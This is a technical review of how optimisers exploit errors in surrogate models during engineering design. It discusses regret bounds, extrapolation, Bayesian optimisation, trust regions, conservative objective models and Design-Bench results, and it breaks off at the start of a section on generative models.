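In the preprint *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?*, Ma and Zhao (2026) examine how much a surrogate's accuracy indicates about the designs it will select. Their first theorem is that a surrogate with an R² arbitrarily close to 1 can still select the worst design. To prove it, they construct a pool in which half the designs are worth 1 and half are worth 0. The surrogate predicts every value exactly, except that it predicts 1.1 for one of the worthless designs. In a pool of 1,000, its R² is 0.995, but it ranks that design first. A surrogate with a very low R² can also select the best design. If two designs are worth 0 and 1 and the surrogate predicts 0 and 3, it chooses correctly with an R² of −7.

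Two surrogates can have the same mean squared error and yet lead an optimiser to a good design in one case and a worthless one in the other. Suppose one design out of 100 is worth 1 and the others are worth 0. With a surrogate that is wrong by 0.2 on every design, the optimiser still picks the good one, because the surrogate predicts at least 0.8 for that design and at most 0.2 for the rest. With a surrogate that is exact except on one worthless design, for which it predicts 2, the optimiser picks the worthless design. The mean squared error is 0.04 in both cases.

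The reason is that the loss from a choice depends on the errors at only two designs. Ma and Zhao restate a known inequality:

$$f(x^*) - f(\hat x) \;\le\; \big[f(x^*)-\hat f(x^*)\big]_+ + \big[\hat f(\hat x)-f(\hat x)\big]_+$$

The left side is the regret, the true performance lost by trusting the surrogate. The right side is the under-prediction of the best design plus the over-prediction of the champion. The subscript means that negative values count as zero. The surrogate's average error over the whole pool can be small even when both of these errors are large.

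They also bound the champion's over-prediction. If the errors average zero and have tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, the expected over-prediction is at most $2\sigma\sqrt{\ln N}$. When all the designs are equally good and their errors are independent and normal, it is at least $0.63\,\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(1-1/N)$, which grows at the same rate. For 1,000 candidates, the lower bound is $1.95\sigma$ and a tighter version of the upper bound is $3.72\sigma$. The worked example's value of 3.24 lies between them. Going from a thousand candidates to a million raises the upper bound by only 41 per cent.

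When a surrogate makes similar errors on similar designs, the effective number of candidates is smaller. A million small variations on one airfoil may have nearly the same error, which would leave the optimiser little difference in error to exploit.

These theorems establish what can happen. Ma and Zhao tested what happens in practice on three tasks for which they had the true result of every candidate: 1,152 settings of a gradient-boosting model, 576 settings of a support-vector classifier, and 15,625 small neural-network architectures. None of them is a physical design problem. They counted a selection as a failure if the surrogate over-predicted its champion's result by more than a set tolerance, which was 5 per cent of the range of results in the first two tasks.

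Ma and Zhao fitted two ridge regressions, which are linear models with a penalty on large coefficients, to the classifier task in the same way. The two models over-predicted similar shares of randomly chosen settings beyond the tolerance, 24.7 and 25.2 per cent. When they were used to select from pools of 1,000, the first failed in 0 per cent of selections and the second in 100 per cent. The pools were random draws from only 576 settings, so any given setting appeared in about four pools out of five, and each model kept selecting the same few settings. A test on random settings could not reveal that the first model's predictions were right for the settings it selected while the second's were wrong.

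The same split appears in a larger sample on the gradient-boosting task. Each of ten ridge fits over-predicted between 28 and 33 per cent of random settings. With wide pools, four failed nearly every time, five failed less than 1 per cent of the time, and one failed 13 per cent of the time. Random forests and nearest-neighbour models also over-predicted up to 33 per cent of random settings, but their failure rate fell to zero as the pools grew. This is probably because they average results from the training data and cannot predict anything better than the best result in that data, whereas a linear model continues its trend indefinitely. On the neural-network task, ridge regression failed in 95 per cent of selections from pools of 100 and in all selections from pools of 1,000.

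R² gave some indication of regret. Across 432 fitted surrogates, its rank correlation with regret was between 0.59 and 0.80 on the two tasks with model settings, but only 0.33 to 0.38 on the neural-network architectures. Checking a sample of champions instead of random designs predicted regret much better.

### Extrapolation

Selection needs a pool of candidates, but many optimisers start with one design and improve it step by step. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Offline Model-Based Optimization*, review methods that search for a better design using only a fixed data set. In the simplest of them, an engineer fits a neural network $f_\phi$ to the data and then repeatedly moves the design in the direction in which the prediction rises fastest:

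$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \eta\,\nabla_x f_\phi(x_t)$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. The update uses the slope of the network and nothing else. Among the training designs that slope resembles the true one. Further out, where designs are out of distribution (unlike the data behind the fit), it depends mostly on the network's architecture and starting weights. The update contains no term that would stop the search at the edge of the data. Kim and colleagues call the resulting false gains "objective hacking".

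A problem with one variable shows this. Suppose $x$ can range from 0 to 10 and the true performance is $100 - 4(x-5)^2$, which peaks at 100 when $x$ is 5. The engineer has results for $x$ equal to 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, and fits a straight line to them. The line is $8 + 24x$, with an R² of 0.96. An optimiser using this line will choose the upper bound, $x = 10$, where the predicted performance is 248 and the true performance is 0. Unlike the errors in the worked example, the line's errors beyond 4 do not average zero, because it over-predicts every design there. Refitting it to more results between 0 and 4 would not help.

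A search space with more variables has far more room outside the data. *WingBench* (Yang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested optimisers and language-model agents on designing wings with 38 variables. Each run had a learned surrogate for guidance and up to 32 CFD evaluations. The search could move each variable up to 3.5 standard deviations from its average in the surrogate's data set. A typical design in the data is about 6 standard deviations ($\sqrt{38}$) from the centre of this space, while a corner is almost 22 away.

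The optimisers often proposed wings unlike those in the data set. Of 6,629 requests for a CFD evaluation, 4,009 returned no score, and in 2,730 of these the program could not produce an acceptable mesh. With the same mesh spacing, it meshed 999 of 1,000 wings from the data set that had already been simulated. The surrogate was trained only on simulations that had converged, and it often predicted strong performance in regions where CFD was unreliable. Models trained to predict the failures also did poorly on the new wings. Their score for telling failures from successes, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, was 0.65 to 0.71 on wings from the data set and 0.41 to 0.75 on the optimisers' proposals. A failed mesh does not prove that a wing is bad, and one of the optimisers did not use the surrogate, so these figures show how far the proposals were from familiar designs but do not measure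 the surrogate's error.

*Simplified Swarm Optimization for Surrogate-Assisted Reliability Design* (Yeh, 2026) did measure that error, on a power module made of chips soldered to layers of copper and ceramic. The design variables were the thicknesses of three layers and the choice of ceramic. Yeh fitted surrogates to 48 finite-element simulations, each taking about three hours, and used them to search for designs with low warpage, low stress in the ceramic and low strain in the solder. Yeh then simulated 13 of the recommended designs.

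Most of the recommended designs lay at the edge of the design space, where the data were sparsest. For the two better optimisers, 82 and 69 per cent had at least one thickness within 1 per cent of its limit. Warpage predictions were still within 1.1 per cent of the simulation, but for the designs with the lowest predicted stress, the stress predictions were 26 per cent below the simulated values. The search produced no design with lower stress than the best in the existing data. The lowest stress among the 13 designs was 12.9 MPa, while one of the 60 modules that Yeh had simulated beforehand had 10.6 MPa.

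Being at the edge of the design space was not enough to cause a large error. The surrogate predicted stress to within 0.3 per cent for the design with the lowest warpage, which had all three thicknesses at their limits. The large errors were in designs chosen for low predicted stress. This would be expected if extrapolation and selection acted together, because errors grow where data are sparse and the search picks designs whose errors make the stress look low. The three largest stress errors on the 12 held-out designs, between 6 and 12 MPa, also came from a sparsely sampled corner, with thin ceramic and thick copper on both faces.

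This case has two caveats. The stress surrogate was weak from the start, with an R² of about 0.3 on the held-out designs, so an ordinary test would have revealed this. The stress value also changed by up to 16 per cent in either direction on a finer mesh, so some of the remaining disagreement may come from the simulation.

### Searching for a design that meets a target

In inverse design, the engineer specifies a response, such as a pressure field or a frequency curve, and searches for a design that produces it. The effect of surrogate error is easy to calculate here. Yang, Azizzadenesheli and Ren (2025), in *Deep Physics Prior for First Order Inverse Optimization*, write $F(a)$ for the true response of design $a$, $F_\theta(a)$ for the surrogate's prediction, $u^*$ for the target and $\Delta(a) = F(a) - F_\theta(a)$ for the surrogate's error. The true mismatch is then

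$$\|F(a)-u^*\|^2 = \|F_\theta(a)-u^*\|^2 + 2\langle F_\theta(a)-u^*,\,\Delta(a)\rangle + \|\Delta(a)\|^2$$

where the angle brackets denote an inner product. The optimiser sees only the first term on the right. If it succeeds completely, the predicted response equals the target and the first two terms are zero. What remains is $\|\Delta(a)\|^2$, so the true mismatch of the finished design is exactly the surrogate's error at that design. Further optimisation cannot reduce it except by accident.

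*Inverse Modeling for Laser Pulse Shape Design in Inertial Confinement Fusion* (2026) shows that the predicted and true mismatches differ by no more than the surrogate's error at the design in question. This bound is reassuring for designs near the data, but it is too loose to offer any protection if the search reaches a design where the error is large.

The Deep Physics Prior experiments indicate the size of the problem. The task was to find a porous material's permeability at every point of a grid from the pressure field it produces. The surrogate was a neural operator, and the prior was a second network that kept the search close to realistic materials. The table gives the relative error in the pressure field for materials with continuously varying permeability and for materials with only two permeability values.

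| Method | Continuous | Two values |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient search from a random start | 0.876 | 0.052 |
| Gradient search from a generated design | 0.134 | 0.013 |
| Random sampling guided by the surrogate | 0.038 | 0.011 |
| Gradient search with the prior | 0.023 | 0.011 |

On the continuous materials, the largest error at any point was 757 for the unrestricted search from a random start and 0.236 with the prior. Yang and colleagues attribute the failure to adversarial examples, inputs with small or unnatural features that make a network's prediction badly wrong. A grid of permeabilities has many values to adjust, and the gradient shows how to change all of them at once. This explanation fits the results, but the comparison lists only one error for each method and omits the mismatch that the surrogate predicted. Without that figure, one cannot tell how much of the 0.876 came from exploiting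 the surrogate's errors and how much from a search that had not converged after its maximum of 100 steps. The error was much smaller on the two-value materials, so the same procedure can be far less harmful on a closely related problem.

*HFORD* (Song, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which designs inductors and transformers for millimetre-wave chips, calls the same failure an "optimization illusion". The search brings the surrogate's predicted mismatch with the target close to zero, but an electromagnetic simulation of the finished design shows a large mismatch. This can occur even when the surrogate is accurate on held-out designs. In the paper's illustration, the predicted and simulated curves have almost the same shape, but the peak has shifted in frequency by enough to miss the target. An error averaged over the whole curve would barely reflect this shift.

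The search often ends where data are scarce, partly because sampling a component's dimensions evenly does not sample its performance evenly. Most combinations of dimensions give ordinary components, so few samples lie near the limit of what is achievable, which is the region designers are interested in.

A surrogate that generates whole response curves can also produce a smooth, plausible curve that no real component has. If the optimiser meets its target with such a curve, it has not found a design with that response.

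Song and colleagues do not measure the illusion. The closest figures they report are the errors found by re-simulating components proposed by three inverse models, which were 12.9 per cent for an ordinary neural network and 4.1 and 2.7 per cent for two versions of a network that predicts several possible geometries with probabilities. These figures compare ways of turning a response into a geometry rather than errors before and after optimisation, so they do not fully support the paper's claim to have eliminated the illusion.

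### When the errors do little harm

A surrogate with inaccurate predictions can still identify a good design if it ranks the designs correctly. Ma and Zhao prove that the design a surrogate ranks first is within a tolerance $\varepsilon$ of the best design in every possible pool if and only if the surrogate never reverses the order of two designs whose true values differ by more than $\varepsilon$. A surrogate that over-predicts every design by the same amount meets this condition, although its predictions are still too high.

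When many designs are almost equally good, the surrogate overestimates the chosen design most, as in the example of three worthless options, but choosing the wrong one sacrifices very little performance. In the support-vector task, a quarter of the settings were within the tolerance of the best. An engineer can accept the overestimate if they only need a good design, but they cannot rely on the prediction to report its performance.

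Restricting the search limits extrapolation, as the confidence constraint did in the study of aircraft shape and control, but it also excludes any better designs outside the permitted region. Even among familiar designs, the search can still select those whose performance the surrogate overestimates.

Smooth responses and plentiful data help as well. Yeh's warpage surrogate had an R² of 0.99 on the held-out designs. The search found a new module that warped 4.8 per cent less than the best one in the database, and the simulation confirmed the improvement. The same optimisers, training set of 48 simulations and design space had produced no real improvement for stress, so the difference lay in how well the data determined each response.

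*Physics-Informed Uncertainty Enables Reliable AI-driven Design* (2026) reports a similar contrast between searches for structures that transmit a band of frequencies (band-pass) and structures that block one (band-stop). A search that relied on the surrogate alone did significantly worse on the band-stop target than one that used the accurate solver for every candidate, but the two performed about equally well on the band-pass target. The paper suggests that this is because band-pass responses are more common in the design space, so the surrogate's training data already contained designs close to the goal. This explanation is plausible but rests on two targets, and a direct test would have to vary the amount of data near the goal while keeping the target fixed. In practice, engineers rarely know in advance where the best designs are, so the data near them usually have to come from simulations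 run during the search.

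## Searching with a surrogate without being misled

Sometimes an engineer can simulate a few promising designs, refit the surrogate and continue the search. In other cases, such as the car task in *ShapeBench*, the search is offline, meaning it has to work from a fixed set of finished simulations. Kim and colleagues point out that uncertainty has opposite roles in the two settings. If new simulations are possible, the search favors designs with uncertain predictions, because simulating them improves the surrogate. An offline search avoids those designs because it has no new simulations to correct a wrong prediction.

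Suppose the best airfoil simulated so far has a lift-to-drag ratio of 100. The surrogate predicts 101 for design A with a standard deviation of 1, and 97 for design B with a standard deviation of 6. A is the safer choice if one has to go straight into production. But if there is time to simulate one first, B may be the more useful one to simulate, since its true ratio could be well above 100.

### Bayesian optimisation

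Bayesian optimisation is the usual method when each simulation takes a lot of computation. *Robust expected improvement for Bayesian optimization* (Christianson and Gramacy, 2023) describes the standard loop. The engineer simulates a small initial sample of designs and fits a Gaussian process to the results. An acquisition function then combines the surrogate's prediction $\mu(x)$ and standard deviation $s(x)$ into one score for each candidate design. The engineer simulates the design with the highest score, refits the surrogate, and repeats these steps until the simulation budget runs out.

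The most popular acquisition function is expected improvement. If larger values are better and $f^+$ is the best result so far,

$$\mathrm{EI}(x) = \big(\mu(x)-f^+\big)\,\Phi(z) + s(x)\,\varphi(z), \qquad z = \frac{\mu(x)-f^+}{s(x)}$$

where $\Phi$ and $\varphi$ are again the cumulative probability and density of the standard normal distribution. This is the average amount by which the design would beat $f^+$, counting any shortfall as zero. It is 1.08 for design A and 1.19 for design B, so the loop simulates B first. If B's standard deviation were 5 instead of 6, its score would be 0.84 and A would go first.

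A confidence bound is simpler:

$$\mathrm{UCB}(x) = \mu(x) + \kappa\,s(x), \qquad \mathrm{LCB}(x) = \mu(x) - \kappa\,s(x)$$

The constant $\kappa$ sets the weight of the uncertainty. With $\kappa = 2$, the upper bound is 103 for A and 109 for B, so a search that can still run simulations picks B. The lower bound is 99 for A and 85 for B, so a cautious offline search picks A.

This loop also limits the damage from surrogate exploitation. If the surrogate over-predicts a design's performance, the acquisition function will probably select that design, but the simulation then returns the true value and the refitted surrogate no longer makes that error. The error wastes one simulation but does not affect the final choice, provided the engineer picks the final design from those already simulated, not from the predictions.

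The method assumes that $s(x)$ is roughly right. If the kernel's length scales are too long, the Gaussian process gives low uncertainty everywhere, expected improvement is close to zero away from the best known design, and the search settles there too early. With many variables, nearly every design is far from the data, so the uncertainty is at its maximum almost everywhere and the search can use up its simulations on the corners of the design space. A failed simulation leaves the surrogate unchanged, so the loop may sample the same region again unless the engineer records the failure as a poor score or models it separately.

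Expected improvement does not favour designs that tolerate small changes. In an example by Christianson and Gramacy, it concentrated simulations in a narrow trough of the function to be minimised, although a wider trough was almost as deep. A part made to ordinary tolerances might miss the narrow one. Their variant replaces each simulated result with the worst prediction within a chosen distance, fits a second Gaussian process to these values, and applies expected improvement to this second model.

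### Trust regions

A trust-region method starts from a design that the engineer has already simulated and lets the optimiser use the surrogate only within a radius $R$ of it. After each step $d$ from the current design $x$, a simulation of the new design gives the ratio of actual to predicted improvement:

$$r = \frac{f(x+d)-f(x)}{\hat f(x+d)-\hat f(x)}$$

A common rule is to halve $R$ if $r$ is below 0.25, double it if $r$ is above 0.75 and the step reached the edge of the region, and otherwise leave it unchanged. The search moves to the new design only if that design is a real improvement.

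In the one-variable example from the previous section, the line $8+24x$ led an unrestricted optimiser to $x=10$, although the true performance, $100-4(x-5)^2$, peaks at $x=5$. A trust-region search that starts at $x=4$ with a radius of 1 first tries $x=5$. The line predicts a gain of 24, but the simulation returns a gain of 4, so $r$ is 0.17. The search accepts the step and halves the radius. It then tries $x=5.5$, where a new line through the two latest results predicts a gain of 2. The simulation shows a loss of 1, so the search stays at $x=5$ and halves the radius again. It landed exactly on the peak by luck, but it would have stopped near the peak in any case.

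In a trust-region search, the surrogate only has to get the slope approximately right near the current design. If its value and slope match the simulation at the centre of the region, the search converges to a local optimum under standard smoothness conditions, but it will not find a better optimum elsewhere. Each step needs at least one simulation. Keeping the slope accurate takes more, and many more when there are many variables, unless an adjoint solver is available. Numerical noise can also stop the search too early. If remeshing changes the lift-to-drag ratio by 0.5, a simulation cannot confirm a predicted gain of 0.3, and the region may shrink to nothing far from any optimum.

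TuRBO, which Eriksson and colleagues introduced in 2019, runs Bayesian optimisation inside a box around the best design so far. The box grows after several successes in a row and shrinks after a run of failures. This keeps the search out of distant corners of the design space and makes Bayesian optimisation more practical for problems with dozens of variables or more.

### Correcting a cheaper simulation

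A reduced simulation often has roughly the right trend and a consistent error. Multi-fidelity methods keep the trend and learn the error:

$$f_{\text{high}}(x) \approx \beta\,f_{\text{low}}(x) + \delta(x)$$

The engineer runs both simulations on a few designs, estimates the scaling factor $\beta$, and fits a Gaussian process $\delta$ to the remaining differences. Suppose CFD gives lift-to-drag ratios that are 8 to 12 lower than XFOIL's on 20 airfoils. Subtracting 10 from every XFOIL result leaves an error of at most 2 on those airfoils, and $\delta$ only has to model how that error depends on shape. XFOIL can score about 6,000 airfoils in the time one CFD run of a complete wing takes.

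The correction works if the low-fidelity model makes similar errors on similar designs. It fails when the search reaches designs dominated by an effect the low-fidelity model misses, such as flow separating from the wing, because a correction fitted to attached flow has to extrapolate. New high-fidelity runs near the current best design guard against this, and a trust region can limit how far the search moves between runs.

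The low-fidelity model can also be a neural surrogate, with the solver used only when the surrogate's predictions are uncertain. *Physics-Informed Uncertainty Enables Reliable AI-driven Design* cites an earlier experiment in which re-simulating the most uncertain 10 per cent of test designs cut the largest error by 50 to 60 per cent, while re-simulating a random 10 per cent made almost no difference.

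### A test on radio-frequency filters

The same paper compares several ways of combining a surrogate with a solver. The task is to design a frequency-selective surface, a repeating metal pattern that transmits some radio frequencies and blocks others. Each cell of the pattern is a 5.4-millimetre square of 18 by 18 pixels, each either metal or empty. Symmetry reduces the 324 pixels to 45 free choices, leaving about 35 trillion possible designs. The researchers spent about two months simulating 10,000 random patterns with a commercial electromagnetic solver, at one to ten minutes each. They then trained a convolutional network to predict how much a pattern transmits and reflects between 20 and 30 GHz.

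They estimated the network's uncertainty in two ways. One was the spread of an ensemble of ten networks. The other used a physical law. The electric field along the surface has to be the same on both sides of the metal, so the transmission $T$ and reflection $R$, which are complex numbers, must satisfy

$$1 + \mathrm{Re}(R) = \mathrm{Re}(T), \qquad \mathrm{Im}(R) = \mathrm{Im}(T)$$

The network was not trained to obey these equations, so the amount by which a prediction violates them indicates error. Computing this violation takes one network instead of the ensemble's ten. On 1,000 held-out designs, the rank correlation with the true error was 0.53 to 0.75 for the violation and 0.54 to 0.75 for the ensemble.

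The optimiser was a particle swarm, in which a group of candidate designs moves through the design space over 30 iterations. In the standard version, each candidate is drawn towards its own best design so far and the best design found by any candidate. A run succeeded if at least one of its selected designs had an average deviation from the target curve below 0.1, as calculated by an accurate in-house solver. The table gives the success rates over 100 runs for a band-stop target and a band-pass target.

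| Search | Band-stop | Band-pass | Time per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate only, with a shared best design | 10% | 0% | 35 s |
| Surrogate only, no shared best design | 28% | 99% | 36 s |
| Guided by physics violation alone | 23% | 96% | 108 s |
| Guided by ensemble disagreement alone | 24% | 99% | 390 s |
| Surrogate and solver, physics violation | 45% | 100% | 158 s |
| Surrogate and solver, ensemble disagreement | 52% | 100% | 444 s |
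| Solver for every candidate | 79% | 100% | 1,419 s |

The standard swarm on the surrogate is a clear example of surrogate exploitation. Most runs reached a predicted deviation below 0.05, the threshold for success, but the solver calculated much larger deviations. Once the surrogate overestimated one design's performance, that design became the shared best and attracted the whole swarm. Removing the shared best design raised the success rate on the band-pass target from 0 to 99 per cent without using any measure of uncertainty.

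The combined searches simulated one design in each iteration. For the first ten iterations, the swarm explored according to the uncertainty measure. After that, it moved towards the designs already simulated, giving more weight to the good ones, and returned to exploring whenever two iterations passed without improvement. The paper's text says that exploration favours high uncertainty, but its published pseudocode selects the lowest value of the measure, so anyone reproducing the method should check this step.

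On the band-stop target, the physics-based search succeeded in 45 per cent of runs, compared with 28 per cent for the surrogate alone. Chance would rarely produce such a difference in 100 runs. Both searches simulated one design per iteration, but the surrogate-only search did so after it had finished, when the results could no longer guide it. The improvement therefore came from how the search used the solver results and the uncertainty measure, and the study does not separate their effects. The abstract's figure of "over 50%" is for the ensemble version, though the paper found no statistically significant difference between that version and the one that succeeded in 45 per cent of runs.

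Simulating every candidate was still the most reliable method per run, succeeding 79 per cent of the time. But nine physics-based runs would fit into the time one such run takes, and if they were independent, at least one would almost certainly succeed. This comparison excludes the two months spent on training data, which are worthwhile only if the team designs many surfaces.

The physical check can miss serious errors, because a predicted curve with its resonance at the wrong frequency can still satisfy both equations exactly. The check would also give no information about a network built to satisfy the equations, since its predictions would never violate them. The study measured the correlation with error only on random designs, not on those the swarm selected.

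### Penalising doubtful predictions offline

Offline methods have to prevent over-prediction or keep the search away from it. One simple precaution is to train several networks and use the lowest of their predictions:

$$\hat f_{\min}(x) = \min_{m=1,\dots,M} f_m(x)$$

If the networks' predictions for a design are independent and normally distributed, the lowest of five is on average 1.16 standard deviations below their mean. Using the lowest prediction therefore acts like a lower confidence bound whose $\kappa$ depends on the number of networks, $M$. The method takes $M$ times as much training as a single network, and it assumes that the networks do not all share the same error.

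Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Boosting Offline Optimizers with Surrogate Sensitivity*, address a related weakness by training a single network to be less sensitive to small changes in its weights. They change the weights slightly at random, measure how often the network's average prediction on the data set shifts by more than a threshold, and penalise frequent shifts during training. This removes some unstable models, but a network can be stable on the data set and still be wrong outside it.

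Conservative objective models, or COMs, which Trabucco and colleagues introduced in 2021, change the surrogate where the optimiser is likely to go. The training loss is

$$L(\theta) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,E_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[(\hat f_\theta(x)-y)^2\big] + \lambda\Big(E_{x\sim\mu}\big[\hat f_\theta(x)\big] - E_{x\sim D}\big[\hat f_\theta(x)\big]\Big)$$

where $D$ is the data set and $\mu$ the set of designs reached by taking a few gradient steps on the current surrogate from designs in the data. The first term is the ordinary fitting error. The second lowers the predictions for designs that the optimiser has just reached and raises them for designs in the data. As training repeats these steps, false peaks near the data tend to disappear before the real search begins. Instead of choosing $\lambda$ directly, an engineer can set a limit on the average gap between the two groups, and the training adjusts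 $\lambda$ to keep within it.

COMs need no new simulations, but each round of training includes a short optimisation, and an existing surrogate must be retrained to use the method. The method assumes that the surrogate overestimates designs found by gradient ascent. If gradient ascent finds a design that really is better, the penalty lowers its predicted value too.

*ROMO* (Chen, Fan and colleagues, 2023) examines how this penalty affects searches that start from poor designs. An engineer may have to start from a poor design when some variables are fixed and no good design in the data has those values. On a three-variable test function with one variable fixed, searches with COMs often stopped at points that were not even local optima. Chen and colleagues suspect that the penalty had created false valleys around these points. The final designs still had a slightly higher average value than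 those from an unpenalised surrogate, 1.13 compared with 1.00, but *ROMO*'s own method, which retrieves similar designs from the data set to support each prediction, reached 1.82.

They also tuned 36 settings of mobile base stations, using data with 138 variables. Conservatism gave no benefit on this task. Searches with COMs averaged a normalised score of 92.2 and searches with an ordinary surrogate averaged 93.2, a difference within the variation between runs.

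### Learning the order of designs

Because the right order is enough to find a good design, Tan, Xue and colleagues (2024), in *Offline Model-Based Optimization by Learning to Rank*, train the surrogate to rank designs. They draw 10,000 random lists of 1,000 designs from the data. The better of their two main losses, ListNet, turns both the true results and the predictions for a list into probabilities and compares them:

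$$L = -\sum_{j} \frac{e^{y_j}}{\sum_i e^{y_i}}\,\log\frac{e^{\hat f(x_j)}}{\sum_i e^{\hat f(x_i)}}$$

The loss gives the most weight to designs with high true results, so errors at the top of the list matter most. Because the loss depends only on differences between predictions, the overall level of the predictions is arbitrary. Tan and colleagues rescale the predictions after training so that the usual step sizes still work.

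To test the idea, they trained five kinds of surrogate with eight random seeds each and measured their errors on good designs withheld from training. Squared error was a poor guide to the quality of the final design. Across five tasks, the rank correlation between accuracy and final performance ranged from −0.57 to 0.24. A measure of how well each surrogate identified the best designs did better on every task, but its correlation was only −0.09 to 0.52, so it is still far from a reliable way to choose a surrogate.

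A ranking surrogate only orders designs, so engineers need a separate model to check constraints such as a stress limit. The surrogate's learned order can also reverse outside the training data. The paper's theoretical guarantee covers linear models and new lists drawn in the same way as the training lists, so it does not cover the designs at the end of a search.

### Keeping the search near the data

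The methods above change the surrogate. A source critic restricts the search instead. It is a second network, $c(x)$, trained to give high scores to designs in the data and low scores to the optimiser's proposals, with a limit on how steeply its output can change. Yao, Gardner and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Adversarial Model-Based Optimization via Source Critic Regularization*, require each proposal to score at least as high as the average design in the data. They build this into the objective:

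$$\max_x\;(1-\alpha)\,\hat f(x) - \alpha\Big(E_{x'\sim D}\big[c(x')\big] - c(x)\Big)$$

The optimiser follows the surrogate alone when $\alpha$ is 0 and only imitates the data when $\alpha$ is close to 1. The method tries 200 values of $\alpha$, updates its choice during the search, and regularly retrains the critic on the latest proposals. In tests with fixed values, no single $\alpha$ worked best on all eight tasks.

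In one of those tasks, designing molecules to score highly on a formula related to how poorly they dissolve in water, the critic avoided a region where the surrogate had large errors. Only 6.7 per cent of the molecules in the data contained a ring. The surrogate's error was 4.6 over all molecules, but 25.5 for those with at least two rings. An ordinary Bayesian search on the surrogate proposed a molecule with two rings, while the search with a critic proposed a long chain without rings that scored 22.1, about twice the best score in the data.

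The critic is a second network that has to be trained throughout the search. Using it also assumes that the surrogate predicts reliably for designs that resemble the data, which may not be true where the response has a jump. If most of the data are ordinary designs, the critic may steer the search away from an excellent one because it looks unusual. A generator trained on existing designs restricts a search in a similar way, but it produces the designs itself.

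### What the benchmarks show

Researchers usually compare offline methods on Design-Bench, a set of tasks that Trabucco and colleagues published in 2022. Each task has a fixed data set from which the benchmark has removed many of the best designs. A method proposes 128 designs, and its score is that of the best one. Zero corresponds to the worst design in the full data set and 1 to the best. Tan and colleagues compared 22 methods on five tasks, including these:

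| Method | Ant robot | D'Kitty robot | Superconductor | TF-Bind-8 | TF-Bind-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best design in the data | 0.565 | 0.884 | 0.400 | 0.439 | 0.467 |
| Gradient search, one network | 0.273 | 0.853 | 0.510 | 0.969 | 0.646 |
| Gradient search, lowest of an ensemble | 0.282 | 0.884 | 0.514 | 0.979 | 0.632 |
| COMs | 0.916 | 0.949 | 0.460 | 0.953 | 0.644 |
| Learning to rank (ListNet) | 0.949 | 0.962 | 0.517 | 0.981 | 0.670 |

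Learning to rank with ListNet had the best average rank, 2.2 out of 22. Taking the lowest prediction of an ensemble made hardly any difference. COMs helped greatly on the robots, where the plain search ended with designs that were about as good as those it was given, or worse. On superconductors, COMs did slightly worse than the plain search. On the Ant task, an ordinary evolutionary optimiser on an unmodified surrogate averaged 1.71, far above every other method, although its results varied widely between seeds.

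The ranking loss alone does not explain ListNet's lead. When Tan and colleagues used the same loss in the plain gradient search, the Ant score rose only from 0.273 to 0.280, compared with 0.949 for their full method. Most of the full method's gain must have come from other differences between the two procedures, such as the training lists and the rescaling.

Few engineering campaigns can check 128 designs. Yao and colleagues also scored each method on a single proposal, using eight tasks, five of them from Design-Bench. The following counts are the number of tasks on which a method's average score beat the best design in its data.

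| Method | One design checked | Best of 128 checked |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient search | 1 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| Gradient search with source critic | 5 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| Bayesian search on the surrogate | 3 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| Bayesian search with source critic | 6 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| COMs | 5 of 8 | 7 of 8 |

The precautions matter most when only one design can be checked. With 128 checks, selecting the best simulated result makes up for many bad predictions. Even so, COMs produced a very poor design on a simple two-variable function in both tests. The Bayesian search with a critic never improved on the data for the D'Kitty robot, which has 56 variables. The gradient search with the same critic did, so the optimiser probably contributed more to the failure than the critic.

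TuRBO did no better than ordinary Bayesian optimisation in the single-proposal test, with an average rank of 9.0 out of 16 compared with 8.8. This makes sense because TuRBO's trust region relies on real results to reveal a bad step. Offline, TuRBO received only the surrogate's predictions, so it counted false improvements as successes.

The 128 proposals may also be nearly identical. Yao, Gee and Bastani (2025) prove in *Diversity By Design* that a search which only maximises the average prediction puts all its proposals on the surrogate's highest-scoring designs. If those designs share an error, checking many of them reveals little more than checking one. To prevent this, they penalise sets of proposals that are distributed differently from the better designs in the data.

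The meaning of a Design-Bench score also depends on how the benchmark obtains the "true" result. The two robot tasks use a physics simulator, and the two TF-Bind tasks, on short DNA sequences, look up values in a table. The tasks on superconductors, fluorescent proteins, gene expression (UTR) and drug-like molecules (ChEMBL) have no such reference for new designs, so Design-Bench scores them with another learned model. The task names in the benchmark's software include the scoring method, such as "Exact" or "RandomForest".

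A high score on a task with a learned reference means that two models agree, and both may make the same errors on unfamiliar designs. One of Tan and colleagues' five tasks and three of Yao and colleagues' eight use a learned reference. The superconductor reference is a random forest, so it cannot score a material above the best one in its training data. The robot tasks are the closest to engineering design, but they have fast simulators and thousands of training designs. None of these results shows how the methods would perform with 50 finite-element runs.

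### Choosing a method

If it is practical to run the whole search on the reference simulation, as with the nine-hour power-converter search, the engineer should do that and skip the surrogate. For smooth problems with many variables where an adjoint solver is available, a gradient search on the simulation is usually the better choice. For other cases, the table gives a starting point. The limits in it are rules of thumb, since no study has compared all these methods on one engineering problem.

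| Reference evaluations during the search | Up to about 20 variables | More variables |
|---|---|---|
| None | Gaussian process with a lower confidence bound | COMs or a source critic, starting from the best known designs |
| Tens | Bayesian optimisation with expected improvement | Fewer variables if possible, otherwise a trust region around the best known design |
| Hundreds to a few thousand | Bayesian optimisation in batches | TuRBO, or a population search that simulates some designs in every round |

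If a faster simulation follows the same trends as the reference, correcting it will usually take fewer reference runs than fitting a surrogate from scratch. Even when no simulations can be run during the search, it is worth reserving a few for the end to test clearly different designs. Kim and colleagues also suggest using an online search to gather informative data, then a cautious offline search to make the final decision once the simulation budget is used up. If the offline search proposes an unsimulated design, the best simulated design is the safer choice until a reference evaluation confirms the new one.

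## Generating candidate designs with generative models

A source critic only scores how closely a proposed design resembles the data, whereas a generative model produces the design itself. A generative model helps most when random settings of the variables rarely give a sensible part. In the airfoil problem from *EngiBench* (Felten et al.), 192 points describe the outline, and placing them at random almost always gives a jagged line. A generator avoids most such outlines by imitating existing designs, but good performance has to come from the training designs, the conditions given to the generator, or a surrogate.

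### How generators learn

A variational autoencoder consists of two networks. The encoder compresses a design $x$ into a short list of latent variables $z$, and the decoder $D$ rebuilds the design from them. Training minimises

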